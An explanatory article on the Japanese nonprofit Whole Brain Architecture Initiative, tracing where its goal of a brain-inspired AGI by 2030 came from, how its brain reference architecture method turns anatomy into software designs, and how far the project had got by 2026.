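# The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and its goal of brain-inspired AGI by 2030

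## Where the 2030 date came from

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) is a Japanese nonprofit that promotes the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) modeled on the human brain. It defines AGI as AI that can solve many kinds of problems, including kinds its designers did not foresee. WBAI was founded in August 2015, with the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa as chair. By November of that year, it had set 2030 as its deadline for building a human-like AGI.

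### The founders and the nonprofit

Yamakawa wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and joined Fujitsu's research laboratories in 1992. In a Dentsu-ho interview, *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか* ("What happens when AI surpasses humanity", 2015), he traced the project to the summer of 2013. He had begun talking with Yuji Ichisugi of the national research institute AIST and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo about whether advances in neuroscience and in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered artificial neural networks) had made a brain-like AI feasible.

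The three held their first open seminar on 19 December 2013, according to *Full Transcript* (2017), a Future of Life Institute interview with Yamakawa. In a January 2017 lecture, *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* ("The whole brain architecture approach"), Yamakawa counted sixteen seminars up to October 2016, with about 200 people at each. One early visitor was the chairman of Dwango, an internet company best known for a video-sharing site. Dwango opened an AI laboratory in October 2014 and made Yamakawa its director.

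The seminar group incorporated as a nonprofit on 21 August 2015, with Matsuo as a vice-chair. Yamakawa wanted the first AGI to be a public good, and he told the Future of Life Institute that private use of the work might divert it from that aim. He also thought the brain suited open development. Volunteers who have never met can each write software for one brain region, because they already know from the anatomy what their part must connect to.

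WBAI's role was modest compared with its goal. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) describes the organisation's purpose as supporting research towards AI with human-like cognitive abilities, and lists seminars, hackathons, teaching materials and software platforms among its activities. Dwango's laboratory did its own development, but WBAI depended on people it did not employ for most of the building work.

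### What WBAI meant to build

The definition of AGI predates the nonprofit. In *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence*, Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014) called an AI general if its designers had built it to acquire a variety of skills rather than for one task. The 2017 lecture added that such a system should learn to solve problems by itself and handle problems its designers had not anticipated.

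Yamakawa (2016), in *汎用性の創発を脳に学ぶために* ("Learning from the brain how generality emerges"), also wrote that a bundle of specialised programs is not AGI, and that AGI need not do everything from the start, learn from a blank slate or be conscious. The article describes two tests of success. People interested in AI in general would ask whether a system learns from experience to solve many different problems, while those interested in human-like AI would ask whether its abilities are as varied as a person's. The second test is more demanding and seems the natural one for WBAI, whose stated goal is a human-like AGI, though Yamakawa conceded that such abilities are hard to measure.

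WBAI bases the goal on what it calls its central hypothesis. According to the 2017 lecture, this hypothesis holds that the brain works by combining machine learners, each with a well-defined function, in a certain way, and that engineers can therefore build a general intelligence that equals or exceeds a human's by imitating that arrangement with artificial learners.

Even if the brain is a set of learning modules, engineers could fail to build a working machine modeled on it if nobody finds a good algorithm for one of the modules, or if a wiring map reveals too little about what passes along the wires. Conversely, a brain that does not divide neatly into modules might still inspire a modular machine that works. The whole brain architecture approach, as its founders called it, is an engineering bet that a rough likeness to the brain is enough. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that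 the brain was "a coarse reference" and that WBAI did not aim to emulate it exactly.

### Why the founders thought the time had come

Yamakawa's 2016 article names two obstacles that had held back brain-inspired AI and argues that both were giving way.

One was the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles perception, planning and language. Its local circuits have nearly the same six-layered structure everywhere, yet different areas do different jobs depending on the signals they receive. This uniformity attracted AGI researchers because a learning method that reproduced one area might also reproduce much of the rest. Until deep learning, though, engineers had no model of the neocortex that could perform useful tasks. Ichisugi put the optimistic case most strongly. The second part of Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015) reports that, at a Tokyo conference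 in September 2015, he called the brain a surprisingly simple information-processing device and said that a network of only about fifty areas carries out all the higher functions of the cortex.

The other obstacle was that neuroscientists understood the behaviour of whole brains and of a few nerve cells, but little in between. By 2016 they could record about a thousand neurons at once in animal experiments and use light to control them. Others were compiling connectomes, which are maps of the connections in a brain. WBAI expected a connectome to serve as something like a circuit diagram. According to the 2017 lecture, machine learning modules can be connected in an enormous number of ways, very few of them useful, and the brain's wiring would narrow the search.

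Yamakawa also matched other brain regions with candidate models. He paired the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, with reinforcement learning, and the cerebellum with the perceptron, an early type of neural network. In the 2017 interview he said that deep learning could partly explain about half of the neocortex's functions. He then supposed, "for argument's sake", that a third of the whole job was done, and said that solving one problem after another would eventually complete it.

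That is possible, but the argument includes no rate of progress. It also doesn't measure how much "partly explain" leaves unexplained, and the last third of the work can take longer than the first two thirds. The 2016 article is more cautious, saying that understanding the brain well enough to simply copy it would probably take many more years, so WBAI would use the brain only as a guide.

The article also identifies a large missing piece, a way to reason with what deep networks learn. These networks store what they learn as patterns spread over many numbers, while classical AI reasons with discrete symbols. A general system needs both. As its range of tasks widens, it will have less data for each task and often no time to collect more, so it must reason from what it already knows. Yamakawa thought engineers could either link the learned patterns to symbols or make systems reason over the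 patterns directly. He had not yet come across any work that tied the second approach to the brain. The article gives good reasons for having started in 2013 rather than 1993, but none for choosing 2030 or any other year as the target.

### The goal of 2015 and the average of 2017

The date appears in a talk that WBAI gave in November 2015 at a workshop on biologically inspired cognitive architectures (BICA), a research field that models AI on the brain's organisation. WBAI said it "aims to build a human-like AGI until 2030" and presented a roadmap from 2015 to 2030 that progressed from a rodent architecture to an ape architecture and then a human one.

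Starting with rodents made practical sense because the wiring map that Yamakawa cited in his 2017 lecture was of a mouse brain. In the same lecture, he sorted mental abilities by whether rodents, apes or humans have them, and marked some as likely to be solved by deep learning within a few years and others as having no foreseeable solution. A roadmap that ends with the human brain thus leaves the least understood abilities for last. More detailed plans followed, with four milestones in 2021 and a new roadmap in 2023.

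Yamakawa's diagrams from these years gave less specific dates. A timeline in the 2016 article shows symbolic reasoning and learning from data converging on a human-like AGI, and ends at "20XX". A similar timeline in the lecture a few months later ends at "202X".

Asked about the odds of human-level AGI in the interview for the Future of Life Institute on 5 April 2017, he said that WBAI had "an official goal to achieve AGI by around 2030". He personally thought it might come soon. He said WBAI arrived at 2030 by averaging its people's individual estimates.

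He did not say how many people gave estimates, what question they answered or how far apart their answers were. The spread matters because very different sets of answers can have the same average. If five members answered 2023, 2025, 2027, 2029 and 2046, their average would be exactly 2030, although four of the five expected AGI sooner. Five answers all within a year of 2030 could have the same average but would show far more agreement. The respondents were also a selected group, since people who doubt that AGI is near have less reason to join an organisation that promotes it.

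The interview came seventeen months after the talk, so it is unclear whether WBAI gathered the estimates before or after setting its goal. WBAI may have averaged its members' estimates in 2015 and adopted the result as its goal, which is the most natural reading of Yamakawa's "we came up with". But his remark is also consistent with WBAI gathering the estimates later, when members already knew the official date and could have moved their estimates towards it.

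Others had proposed similar dates before WBAI existed. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on the future of AI, summarises two polls taken at the annual research conference on AGI. Its *AGI-09 Survey* reports that 21 attendees in 2009 gave a median date of 2040 for a 50 per cent chance that AI would pass a Turing test, which means holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a human. Its *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half of 60 respondents in 2011 expected AGI before 2030. Yamakawa knew of both polls, since his 2014 paper with Arakawa and Ichise refers to them, but he did not mention either in the interview, so a link between them and WBAI's date is only a guess.

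That 2014 paper also gives reason to doubt the method behind the average. It observes that for several decades experts had been predicting that AGI was a few decades away. It argues that anyone who wants to offer more than a hope should list the cognitive functions an AGI needs, compare them with the available techniques and analyse the gaps, and averaging opinions involves none of these steps.

Yamakawa's own estimate had also moved later. He recalled predicting, in a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in about 2011 or 2012, that human-level AI would arrive in 2023. By 2017 he was inclined to accept 2029.

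### A target and a forecast

The 2029 figure came from the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had a following in Japan. At the 2015 Tokyo conference, Takuya Matsuda of Kobe University, the author of a popular book on the subject, repeated Kurzweil's timetable of human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045, driven by machines that surpass all of humanity combined. Ben Goertzel, a leading figure in AGI research, cited an expert median of 2040 the same day, according to the first part of the Dentsu-ho report. WBAI's date was close to Kurzweil's and ten years earlier than the one Goertzel cited. It was not eccentric, at least among people who worked on AGI. Ryota Kanai, chief executive of Araya, also said 2030 in a light-hearted round of guesses at a 2018 conference, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*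 (2018).

Most of these dates are forecasts of what someone expects to happen, but WBAI's 2015 goal is a target for what the group means to build. A forecaster who expects to be wrong should change the forecast, but a group can sensibly aim for a date it will probably miss, because a deadline helps organise work and attract helpers.

In the 2017 interview, Yamakawa treated 2030 as both a goal and a forecast. Asked about probabilities, he gave the official goal, then supported it with an average of what WBAI's people expected. He added that an organisation promoting AGI would not put its development a century away, well past the average estimate. That is a reason for choosing a target, but it isn't evidence of when AGI will arrive.

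WBAI's target and Yamakawa's forecast differ in *The Future of AI*, the abstract of a lecture at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences. Yamakawa wrote that the world was more likely to see the birth of AGI after 2030, and a few lines later that WBAI was "targeting to complete the development of human-like AGI by 2030". Both statements can be true if WBAI hoped to beat the general expectation, but then its target was more ambitious than its chair's own forecast.

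The forecast could also come true without WBAI meeting its target. If a company with no interest in neuroscience builds an AGI in 2028, the 2030 forecast will have been roughly right, but WBAI will still not have built a human-like AGI from the architecture of the brain. WBAI kept to the target in its own planning, and in 2018 it divided its work into phases that run to 2029.

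## How the initiative plans to turn the brain into software

WBAI set its deadline before it had a method for building the software. In a September 2021 press release from the University of Tokyo, Yamakawa recalled that it was unclear at first how anyone could build brain-like software from what neuroscientists then knew. The release announced a paper in *Neural Networks* in which he proposed a method.

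In *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), Yamakawa returns to the argument from his 2017 lecture that the brain's wiring can narrow the search for a working combination of modules. Twenty modules have 380 possible one-way links between them. Since each link can be present or absent, there are about 10^114 possible wiring diagrams, even before choosing what each module should compute. A machine could do the search, but Yamakawa thought it would take more computing power than researchers could get for the time being.

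Using the brain as a guide is difficult because few researchers know both neuroscience and software engineering, and training more takes years. The literature on the brain is also too large for any one person to turn into a design.

### Separating the design from the coding

Yamakawa's solution splits the job in two. People who know neuroscience write a specification, the brain reference architecture (BRA), in a standard format. Programmers then build software from it without needing to know much about the brain. The BRA has one part for anatomy and one for function.

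The anatomical half, called the brain information flow (BIF), is a directed graph: nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a circuit, which can be as large as the whole visual cortex or as small as one cell type in one area. Circuits can overlap. Each arrow is a connection, a bundle of nerve fibres that carries signals one way. Designers can also record how many cells a circuit has, which chemical it uses to signal and roughly how many fibres a connection contains.

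The smallest node is the uniform circuit, a group of neurons of one type in one region. Yamakawa chose this unit because a receiving neuron identifies the sending neuron's type biochemically, at the point of contact, so it cannot tell members of a uniform circuit apart by type. He therefore treats the group's output as a single variable passed between pieces of software, though that variable can be a long list of numbers. Every arrow in the BIF must start from a uniform circuit but can end at a circuit of any size.

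This level of detail is a compromise. A diagram showing only the neocortex, hippocampus, basal ganglia and cerebellum would be too coarse to reproduce what the brain does, while one that included the chemistry inside each neuron would be very hard to design from, and the resulting software would need a lot of computing power.

The data also come from several species. Yamakawa used human data mainly for the neocortex and often relied on data from rodents and other primates for the rest, so he called the result chimeric. For mice, designers can estimate the number of fibres in a connection by multiplying the sending region's cell count by the share of its output that goes to the target, but in 2021 nobody had comprehensive cell counts for the human brain.

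The functional half of the BRA is the hypothetical component diagram (HCD). Software engineers use component diagrams to show the parts of a program and what each part passes to the others. An HCD does the same for a brain region, and every component in it must correspond to a circuit in the BIF. Yamakawa calls it hypothetical because nothing guarantees that the brain works that way.

### From anatomy to a hypothesis about function

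Neuroscientists usually find out what a circuit does by looking for activity that tracks something in the outside world. They discovered place cells, for instance, by noticing neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. This method works well in brain areas close to sensory input or muscle control, or where a signal has an obvious meaning such as reward. In most of the brain, though, neurons respond to mixtures of many things and the correlations are hard to interpret.

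Yamakawa wanted a procedure that would work where those clues are missing. His three-step method, Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID), relies on anatomy, which researchers have mapped across almost the whole brain, at least in rodents.

1. Designers collect the anatomy around a region and enter it in the BIF. At the same time they settle the region's boundaries and its top-level function, the overall job that it does, and check that some set of components could turn the region's inputs into its outputs.
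2. They break the top-level function into smaller functions in as many ways as they can think of, matching each piece to a circuit and each exchange of data to a connection. Every result is a candidate HCD.
3. They reject candidates that contradict findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. The surviving diagrams give each circuit a proposed function and each connection a proposed meaning.

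The method assumes that the brain can be broken down into components as if someone had designed it. Yamakawa concedes that this may not work, but argues that natural selection tends to preserve mechanisms that serve a purpose. The first HCD made this way placed path integration, an animal's running estimate of its position from its own movements, in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus.

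### The basal ganglia as an example

Yamakawa illustrates the format with the basal ganglia and a form of reinforcement learning called actor-critic. One part of the program, the critic, estimates how good the current situation is, and another, the actor, selects an action. The program improves both by comparing predicted results with actual ones.

His example matches four uniform circuits with four software components. One part of the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, corresponds to a component that calculates the values of possible actions. The substantia nigra pars compacta, a cluster of cells that release dopamine, corresponds to a component that calculates the temporal-difference error. The dopamine pathway in the BIF therefore becomes a line in the HCD that carries this error.

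The standard formula for the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the estimated value of the situation the learner was in, V(s′) is the estimated value of the one it has reached, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, the new situation is worth 2 and the old one was worth 2.5. Then δ = 1 + 1.8 − 2.5 = 0.3. Things went slightly better than expected, so the critic raises its estimate of the old situation and the actor becomes more inclined to repeat the action. Without the reward, δ would have been −0.7 and both adjustments would have gone the other way.

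A programmer can tell from this diagram which components to write and what each must send to the others, without knowing what dopamine is. But the example is a favourable one, because researchers already had the algorithm and a well-known account of how it maps onto the basal ganglia. It shows how designers can write down a theory of a brain region, but not that they can use SCID to find one for a region that nobody understands.

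### Building the software and merging it

Programs made of several learning modules are hard to control because each module may learn something other than what its designer intended, and its errors affect the modules connected to it. Yamakawa therefore recommends stub-driven development. Programmers first connect simple placeholders, or stubs, that follow fixed rules. Once the whole system runs, they replace the stubs with learning modules one at a time. In the basal ganglia example, they could start with a fixed table of action values and later replace it with a neural network. If the program then started to fail, they would know to check the network first.

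The result would still be a program for one task. An AGI has to use what it learns in one task to solve another, and Yamakawa plans to achieve this through merge development. Two teams writing programs for different tasks without a common reference will probably divide the work differently, and nobody will be able to tell which parts overlap. If both teams follow the BRA, they can see which of their components correspond to the same brain circuits and merge those.

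For each pair, the teams could keep the version that is more faithful to the BRA or write a new algorithm that combines the strengths of both. Keeping one version is easier, but it may be unable to do the other program's task, since the paper allows for components that represent the same circuit but perform different functions. A new algorithm that did both jobs would bring the software closer to generality, but programmers can learn from the BRA only where they need one. In 2021, WBAI was still planning to merge components.

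Yamakawa also worried that software would drift from the brain during development, so he proposed two kinds of check. The first, adequacy, compares the BRA with neuroscience. Reviewers ask whether published findings support each piece of anatomy and whether the HCD could perform the region's function. The *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (Yamakawa, 2022, revised 2024) also uses language models to assess some of the designers' explanations of how parts of a function fit together.

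The second check, fidelity, compares the software with the BRA. Evaluators can test whether the program has the same structure as the BIF, whether its components behave as the HCD specifies, whether their activity resembles recordings from neurons, and how well the whole system performs. They could also disable a component and see whether the program fails in the way a patient with damage to that brain region does. Comparisons with neural recordings and brain injuries are much more informative than the other tests because they test the hypothesis itself. A program can match its HCD even when the HCD is wrong, and it can perform well without resembling a brain.

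### Four milestones without dates

The 2021 paper sets four milestones on the way to a brain-inspired AGI. WBAI would first complete a BIF for almost the whole brain, then HCDs and then integrated software, each with the same coverage. The fourth milestone is reached when researchers can run that software in a virtual environment and explore possible AGI designs, within limits that they keep updating as neuroscience advances.

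Reaching the fourth milestone would therefore provide a good place to look for an AGI, but not yet an AGI itself. The paper does not estimate how long the search would take. Yamakawa also concedes that "something may still be lacking" even when all the brain's mechanisms seem to work together. He expects the missing pieces to become apparent at that stage.

Neither the paper's preprint nor the university's release gives dates for these steps, unlike the 2015 roadmap, which ran to 2030. Because the most uncertain work comes last, WBAI could finish both halves of the BRA in time for that deadline and still not know how far it was from an AGI.

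### Whether the wiring narrows the search enough

The method depends on anatomy ruling out most wrong hypotheses. A wiring diagram can exclude a hypothesis only if the diagram lacks a connection the hypothesis needs. Suppose a region contains three circuits in a chain and performs three operations that must run in order. The operations can be assigned to the circuits in six ways, and only one fits the chain. If every circuit connects to every other, all six fit.

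Two January 2025 datasets by Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues show that the same wiring can fit different accounts of what a circuit does. Both describe the six-layered circuit that repeats across the neocortex and take its anatomy from the same seven publications. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsDecisionMaking* interprets the circuit as a mechanism for choosing actions. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference* interprets it as a mechanism for working out the state of the world from noisy evidence. In the table, IT neurons send signals within the cerebral hemispheres, and PT neurons send them down towards the brainstem and spinal cord.

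| Cells | Output if the circuit chooses actions | Output if the circuit infers the state of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 IT | Value of an action | Adjusted sensory evidence |
| Layer 3 IT | Prediction | Prediction |
| Layer 4 excitatory | Reward | Sensory evidence |
| Layer 5 IT | Value of the situation | Expectation before new evidence |
| Layer 5 PT | Policy for choosing actions | Belief after new evidence |
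| Layer 6 IT | Decision | Most probable estimate |

Both interpretations may be right. Kenji Doya, a co-author of both datasets, had earlier proposed that inference and control are mathematically two sides of one process, so the same circuit might do either. But a programmer can't tell from the wiring which of the two a given patch of cortex is doing. Recordings might reveal this by showing whether cells in layer 4 respond to reward or to sensory evidence. The team presents its assignments as hypotheses that experimenters can test.

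Yamauchi and colleagues add that the known anatomy is incomplete, especially for connections to inhibitory neurons, and that they used only the known connections their computation required. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but it does not treat the unused connections as evidence against the model.

Yamakawa had expected several HCDs to fit the same circuit, so in 2021 he proposed registering all of them, including ones that contradict each other, provided that each meets a minimum standard. Neuroscientists often cannot yet decide between rival theories, and discarding one too early might eliminate the right one. WBAI later opened a portal, BRAES (2023), to review and publish the data. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023), in its 2024 revision, tells designers who are left with only one HCD that they may not have listed enough candidates.

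This protects against error, but it also widens the search that copying the brain was meant to narrow. If fifty regions had just two surviving HCDs each, there would be about 10^15 combinations. That is still far fewer than an unguided search would face, and many would fail because the HCDs of neighbouring regions have to be consistent about the signals that pass between them. WBAI relies on this constraint, and its guide says that the constraints on a small region are "too weak". It advises designers to choose a reasonably wide region so that they can reject more candidates.

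Wide regions cause a different problem. Yamakawa and colleagues conceded in *Brain-consistent architecture for imagination* (2024) that the original SCID method does not work for them, because mapping a broad region down to its uniform circuits and breaking an abstract ability into functions that small are both complex tasks. Designers thus need regions large enough for the wiring to rule out wrong answers but small enough to analyse, and neither document shows that such regions exist for most of the brain.

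The 2024 paper's remedy is to start from function. Designers define an ability, list what it requires, invent components that would meet those requirements, and only then look for brain regions that could implement them. If they find none, they divide the function differently. Applied to imagination, the procedure gave five components, among them a memory in the neocortex, a recorder in the hippocampus, and a router in the thalamus and basal ganglia. This makes large abilities manageable, but designers now use anatomy mostly to check a design they already have. The authors intend to apply the original method afterwards, within each smaller region.

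Anatomy constrains designers even less where data are missing. Where researchers know only that two large areas connect, the data manual lets designers infer a link between smaller circuits inside them. Where the database has no suitable uniform circuit, the design guide lets them define a temporary one and label it "makeshift". Without such rules, WBAI would have to wait for neuroscience to fill the gaps, but every makeshift circuit is shaped by the hypothesis that anatomy is supposed to constrain.

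### How much of the brain engineers need to understand

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more hopeful case for brain-inspired AGI in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He thinks the brain probably does some things in ways people will never work out in practice. One of his examples is a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson produced by simulated evolution in 1996. It did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts, apparently by exploiting physical side effects such as electromagnetic coupling. Evolution may have exploited similar effects in neurons, which a wiring diagram would not show.

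Byrnes also cites a group of about thirty neurons in crustaceans that drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. Biologists have its full wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but still cannot fully explain how it works. His other example is a 2017 wiring map of a motion detector in the fruit fly, which did not settle which of two rival models was correct, even though it marked the excitatory and inhibitory connections. Byrnes took both cases from a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, and had not checked them himself. If they are accurate, they are a problem for WBAI's plan, because these maps are more detailed than a BIF and the circuits are much simpler than a human cortex.

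Byrnes nevertheless concludes that engineers can ignore most of this complexity. The stomach circuit produces a steady rhythm, which a programmer can produce with a single line of code. He argues that if a circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and why it helps, then write their own code to do it. This supports WBAI's decision to specify functions without simulating neurons. It gives less support to starting from anatomy, because the programmer in his example never consults the wiring diagram. The function-first procedure of 2024 is closer to his recommendation to look for useful algorithms with some knowledge of computing, neuroscience and behaviour.

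The argument is strongest where the function is obvious, as it is for a rhythm. Nobody has an equally short description of what the claustrum or most of the prefrontal cortex contributes, and SCID is meant to find one. Byrnes calls his belief that researchers already vaguely understand the neocortex a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He is even less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct may have evolved because it helped in slightly more situations than it harmed, and may have no neat specification to recover.

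WBAI's second milestone requires HCDs for those regions too. If Byrnes is right about them, WBAI may not be able to reach that milestone in full. It would then need to work out which parts of the brain an AGI can do without, and the 2021 paper does not rank them.

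## Progress against the date, as of December 2026

WBAI's progress can be measured against the four milestones of 2021 without guessing how far off an AGI is. WBAI has to map the wiring of nearly the whole brain, propose what each part computes, build software that joins the parts, and then look for an AGI among versions of that software. In 2024, its researchers were still working out how to finish the first step.

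### A wiring map of the whole brain

Since 2022, Yamakawa has led a University of Tokyo project funded by a ¥74.36 million Japanese government grant that runs until March 2027. The grant is for research on how behaviour changes, not for AGI, but the team uses it to build BRA data.

Building the BIF by hand takes too much labour, so the team first tried to extract connections from the figures in neuroscience papers. This worked for figures laid out like flowcharts. Later in the 2022 fiscal year, large language models became available, and the team found that it could probably get the same information from the papers' text. In the *2022 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* on KAKEN, the public database of such grants, the team conceded that the change of plan had left it with little usable wiring data. It still graded its progress as better than planned. It had already finished a first version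 of BRAES, its publishing portal, which it had scheduled for the second half of the project.

The team then entered data from about 250 papers with the help of language models, according to its fiscal 2023 report in KAKEN's *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*. It also worked on ways to check whether the extracted data were credible and to estimate the hierarchy of areas in the human neocortex. It next aimed to add anatomical data from as much of the brain as possible.

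The team did not give the percentage of the brain that the data cover, and it can't be worked out from the number of papers. As a rough comparison, the cortical datasets of January 2025 drew the anatomy of one repeating circuit from seven publications. At seven separate papers per circuit, 250 papers would cover about 35 circuits. The true figure could be much higher, because a single paper can describe many connections, or lower if several papers describe the same ones.

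Yamakawa and his colleagues continued to publish roadmaps during development. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2023) published *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development*. Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024) followed with a more specialised roadmap, *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain*. They argued that the anatomical literature is so large and varied that covering the entire brain requires techniques for building the BIF automatically, and they proposed a sequence for developing those techniques.

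So the first milestone was unmet in 2024, and some of the tools for meeting it had yet to be developed. Language models have improved a great deal since then and are well suited to reading papers, but they cannot extract data that nobody has measured. In 2021 Yamakawa wrote that neuroscience was still far from providing the ideal data, which would describe every uniform circuit in the brain and the connections between them. Automation could therefore give WBAI a map of nearly the whole brain fairly soon, but the map would be coarse where experiments are missing.

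### What each part computes

The second milestone, a set of HCDs for nearly the whole brain, is harder to speed up. After the first HCD, on path integration, Yamakawa used SCID to propose what the signals between areas of the neocortex mean. By 2021 others were applying SCID to the claustrum and to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. The grant team later built BRA data on the amygdala, focused on fear and motivation, as part of a plan for language models that interact with more emotion.

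Some of this work has led to published datasets. The University of Tokyo's publication list, *Brain-Inspired Intelligence*, includes a July 2024 dataset on part of CA1, a subdivision of the hippocampus, and its surroundings. The two cortical datasets followed six months later.

Those two cover a lot of tissue because the circuit they describe repeats across the neocortex. But Yamauchi and colleagues mapped only the circuit's local wiring and reduced the rest of the brain to five outside regions: higher cortex, lower cortex, the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine. They wrote that their HCDs were limited to inference and decision-making, and that other functions of the cortex would need further work. A programmer could not learn from these data what a language area does differently from a visual area.

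According to the file dates, Yamauchi and colleagues created the pair between 5 August 2024 and 18 January 2025, about five and a half months. A single team that spent as long on each of the fifty cortical areas Ichisugi counted in 2015 would need about 23 years. This estimate is rough because later teams could reuse the shared circuit and several could work at once, but WBAI would need many more contributors or much faster methods to meet its 2030 goal.

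The grant team opened BRAES early to get help from researchers elsewhere, because HCDs take so much labour. It also planned to use language models to check proposed functions and automate part of the design. WBAI also began holding workshops where researchers present BRA data and papers describing the data. Yamakawa's invitation to the first, *1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, announced a three-hour online meeting on 16 July 2024 with a keynote by Kenji Doya, four presentations and a tutorial on making BRA data.

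More than 100 people attended the first workshop, according to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Call for Data & Papers* (2024) for the second. WBAI planned the second workshop for 24 February 2025, in Tokyo and online. According to WBAI's *Call for Participation*, it took place during the first hackathon of the wider research programme that funds Yamakawa's grant. WBAI held another workshop in November 2025.

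An audience of 100 is respectable for a technical data format, but the plan depends on how many of those people go on to build datasets. Yamakawa is an author of all three datasets from 2024 and 2025 described here. Outside researchers also contributed, including Doya and Naohiro Yamauchi of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. But they collaborated with the core group, which is still some way from the 2017 plan for volunteers to build their parts of the brain without ever meeting.

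### Software that runs

WBAI had working programs before it had much BRA data. At a hackathon in 2018, the winning system performed five of six eye-movement tasks. In 2022 the grant team returned to eye movements, this time starting from BRA data. It described active vision (moving the eyes to gather information) and implemented the description mainly with reinforcement learning. The team reported that the program could perform a gaze-shifting task using the same kind of computation as the brain, and thought the architecture might later handle the various eye-movement tasks people can do.

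The second program is more important for WBAI's method because the team turned a BRA into running software. It models only a small part of the brain, and one that is favourable to model, because eye movements are easy to measure and the circuits that control them lie close to the muscles, where neuroscientists' usual methods work best.

The team also improved BriCA, a framework for connecting many computing modules into one system, and planned to try implementing regions that already had a BRA, such as the hippocampus and amygdala. Its fiscal 2023 report still listed software for "several" brain organs among its future tasks, and an integrated program for the whole brain would have to come after that.

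In *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the whole brain architecture approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". BITS is their attempt to make this easier. Developers implement an HCD's components as uniform circuits. For each component, they choose either a model that imitates the electrical spikes of neurons, which is closer to biology, or a more abstract neural network, which needs less computing power.

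The developers then run the kinds of fidelity checks Yamakawa suggested in 2021, including simulated injuries and comparisons with brain recordings. BITS combines these checks in one procedure, with repeated rounds of correction.

Choosing a model for each circuit should save a lot of computing power, since developers can reserve the more computationally demanding spiking models for circuits where the timing of spikes matters. This does not solve the problem of scale by itself. A program that mixes spiking and abstract models must convert spikes into the numbers that abstract networks use, and a fault in one circuit can still disrupt neighbouring circuits. BITS is a way of building and testing parts of a brain, but the third milestone requires nearly all the parts to work together.

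Researchers cannot reach the fourth milestone, an environment for exploring possible AGIs, before they have that software. In the 2021 release, Yamakawa described this last stage as mostly merging and tuning modules from different projects. Developers would also keep improving their measures of ability until the system was competent enough to count as an AGI, so part of defining success would fall in the final stage.

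WBAI was still active in 2026. In April, *WBAI Incentive Award 2026* (Yamakawa, 2026) invited nominations for an annual ¥50,000 prize and announced the organisation's eleventh symposium for that summer or autumn. It referred to advancing brain-inspired AI but gave no date for AGI.

### An AGI from WBAI's own project

How close the 2030 goal is depends on what counts as meeting it. Under the strictest reading, which also best fits the 2015 wording, WBAI and its collaborators must build a human-like AGI based on the brain's architecture.

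The initiative has about four years left to complete the wiring map, propose functions for regions that nobody understands, write and merge the software, and find whatever "may still be lacking" at the end. It took longer than that to get from a method to a few datasets and small programs. It is very unlikely to do all this by 2030 at anything like its past pace on a budget of around ¥15 million a year, which is roughly what the grant provides.

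Progress could speed up if AI did most of the work. By 2026 it had become plausible that AI agents could read the whole anatomical literature, generate thousands of HCDs and write software to test each one. This is WBAI's best hope of meeting its deadline. But an AI able to work out the functions of the human brain and build a working copy of them would have to solve a wide range of problems that its designers had not foreseen, so it would probably be an AGI by WBAI's own definition. The brain-like system would then be the second AGI, even if it arrived on time.

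### A brain-inspired AGI from anyone

WBAI always meant to promote other people's work, so its goal could be read more loosely as met if any group built an AGI modelled on the brain. Recent winners of its prize show how broad this field is. Meysam Hashemi, a 2025 winner, helped build a "virtual brain twin" from the brain wiring of individual patients, which is closer to medicine than to AGI. Aran Nayebi, who won the same year, works on reverse-engineering natural intelligence with embodied agents.

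By February 2023, Ichisugi, who had called the brain surprisingly simple in 2015, had listed ten years of changes in the field in slides on the AIST website. He wrote that AI described by its makers as brain-inspired had failed, naming Jeff Hawkins, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio. Techniques that were not brain-like had succeeded, he wrote, including large language models and the transformer, the neural network design behind them. He wondered whether the makers of brain-inspired AI had failed because they did not understand both the brain and AI deeply enough, and noted that few people do. He saw BRA-driven development as a response to the shortage of such people.

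His explanation may be right, but the other group's success is evidence that such people are not needed. WBAI argued for copying the brain because separate learning modules can be connected in an enormous number of ways. Engineers who trained transformers largely avoided that problem by stacking copies of one design and training the network on a great deal of data, during which its parts took on different functions. The brain's wiring may still be a good guide to assembling modules, but the leading companies did not need to assemble a brain's worth of them by hand.

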